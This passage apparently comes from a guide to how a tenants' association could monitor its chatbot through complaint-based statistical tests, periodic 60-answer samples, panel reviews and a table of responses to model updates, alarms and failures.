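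The test needs each group's share of the people using the chatbot, which may be quite different from its share of the membership. If month-to-month tenants ask half of all the questions, a test based on membership shares could raise an alarm even if they are treated no worse than others. The basic version also treats reports as independent, so one member who files ten reports could count as much as ten members who file one each. Counting at most one report per member each month would help.

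More importantly, the test compares groups with each other. If an update raised the violation rate from 1 to 5 per cent for everyone, complaints might increase fivefold, but each group's share would stay the same and the test would not detect the change. The tenants also need random samples, and could repeat the 60-answer check every three months.

An alarm should prompt the panel to look more closely and make the judgment itself. It could draw 60 recent conversations from the flagged group, with permission, and judge them in the usual way. If a landlord's friends filed false reports, they could then force the association to do a review but couldn't remove the chatbot by themselves.

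| Event | What happens at once | What the panel then does |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the base model | The accepted version stays in use | Judges 60 answers, then 181 more if it finds a violation |
| Members change a norm | The old norm stays in force | Judges answers in the situations the norm covers |
| The association wants a new use | The chatbot stays off for that use | Audits it and judges a separate sample |
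| The reports raise an alarm | Members in the affected group get a warning | Judges recent conversations from that group |
| Someone confirms a grave failure | The association switches off that use the same day | Finds the cause before the use can resume |
| A year passes | The acceptance lapses unless members have renewed it | Runs the full test before the renewal vote |

Any ten members should also be able to ask for a review, because one person's account will never form a statistical pattern. For example, a tenant who left the building after signing may be the only person who knows what the chatbot told her.
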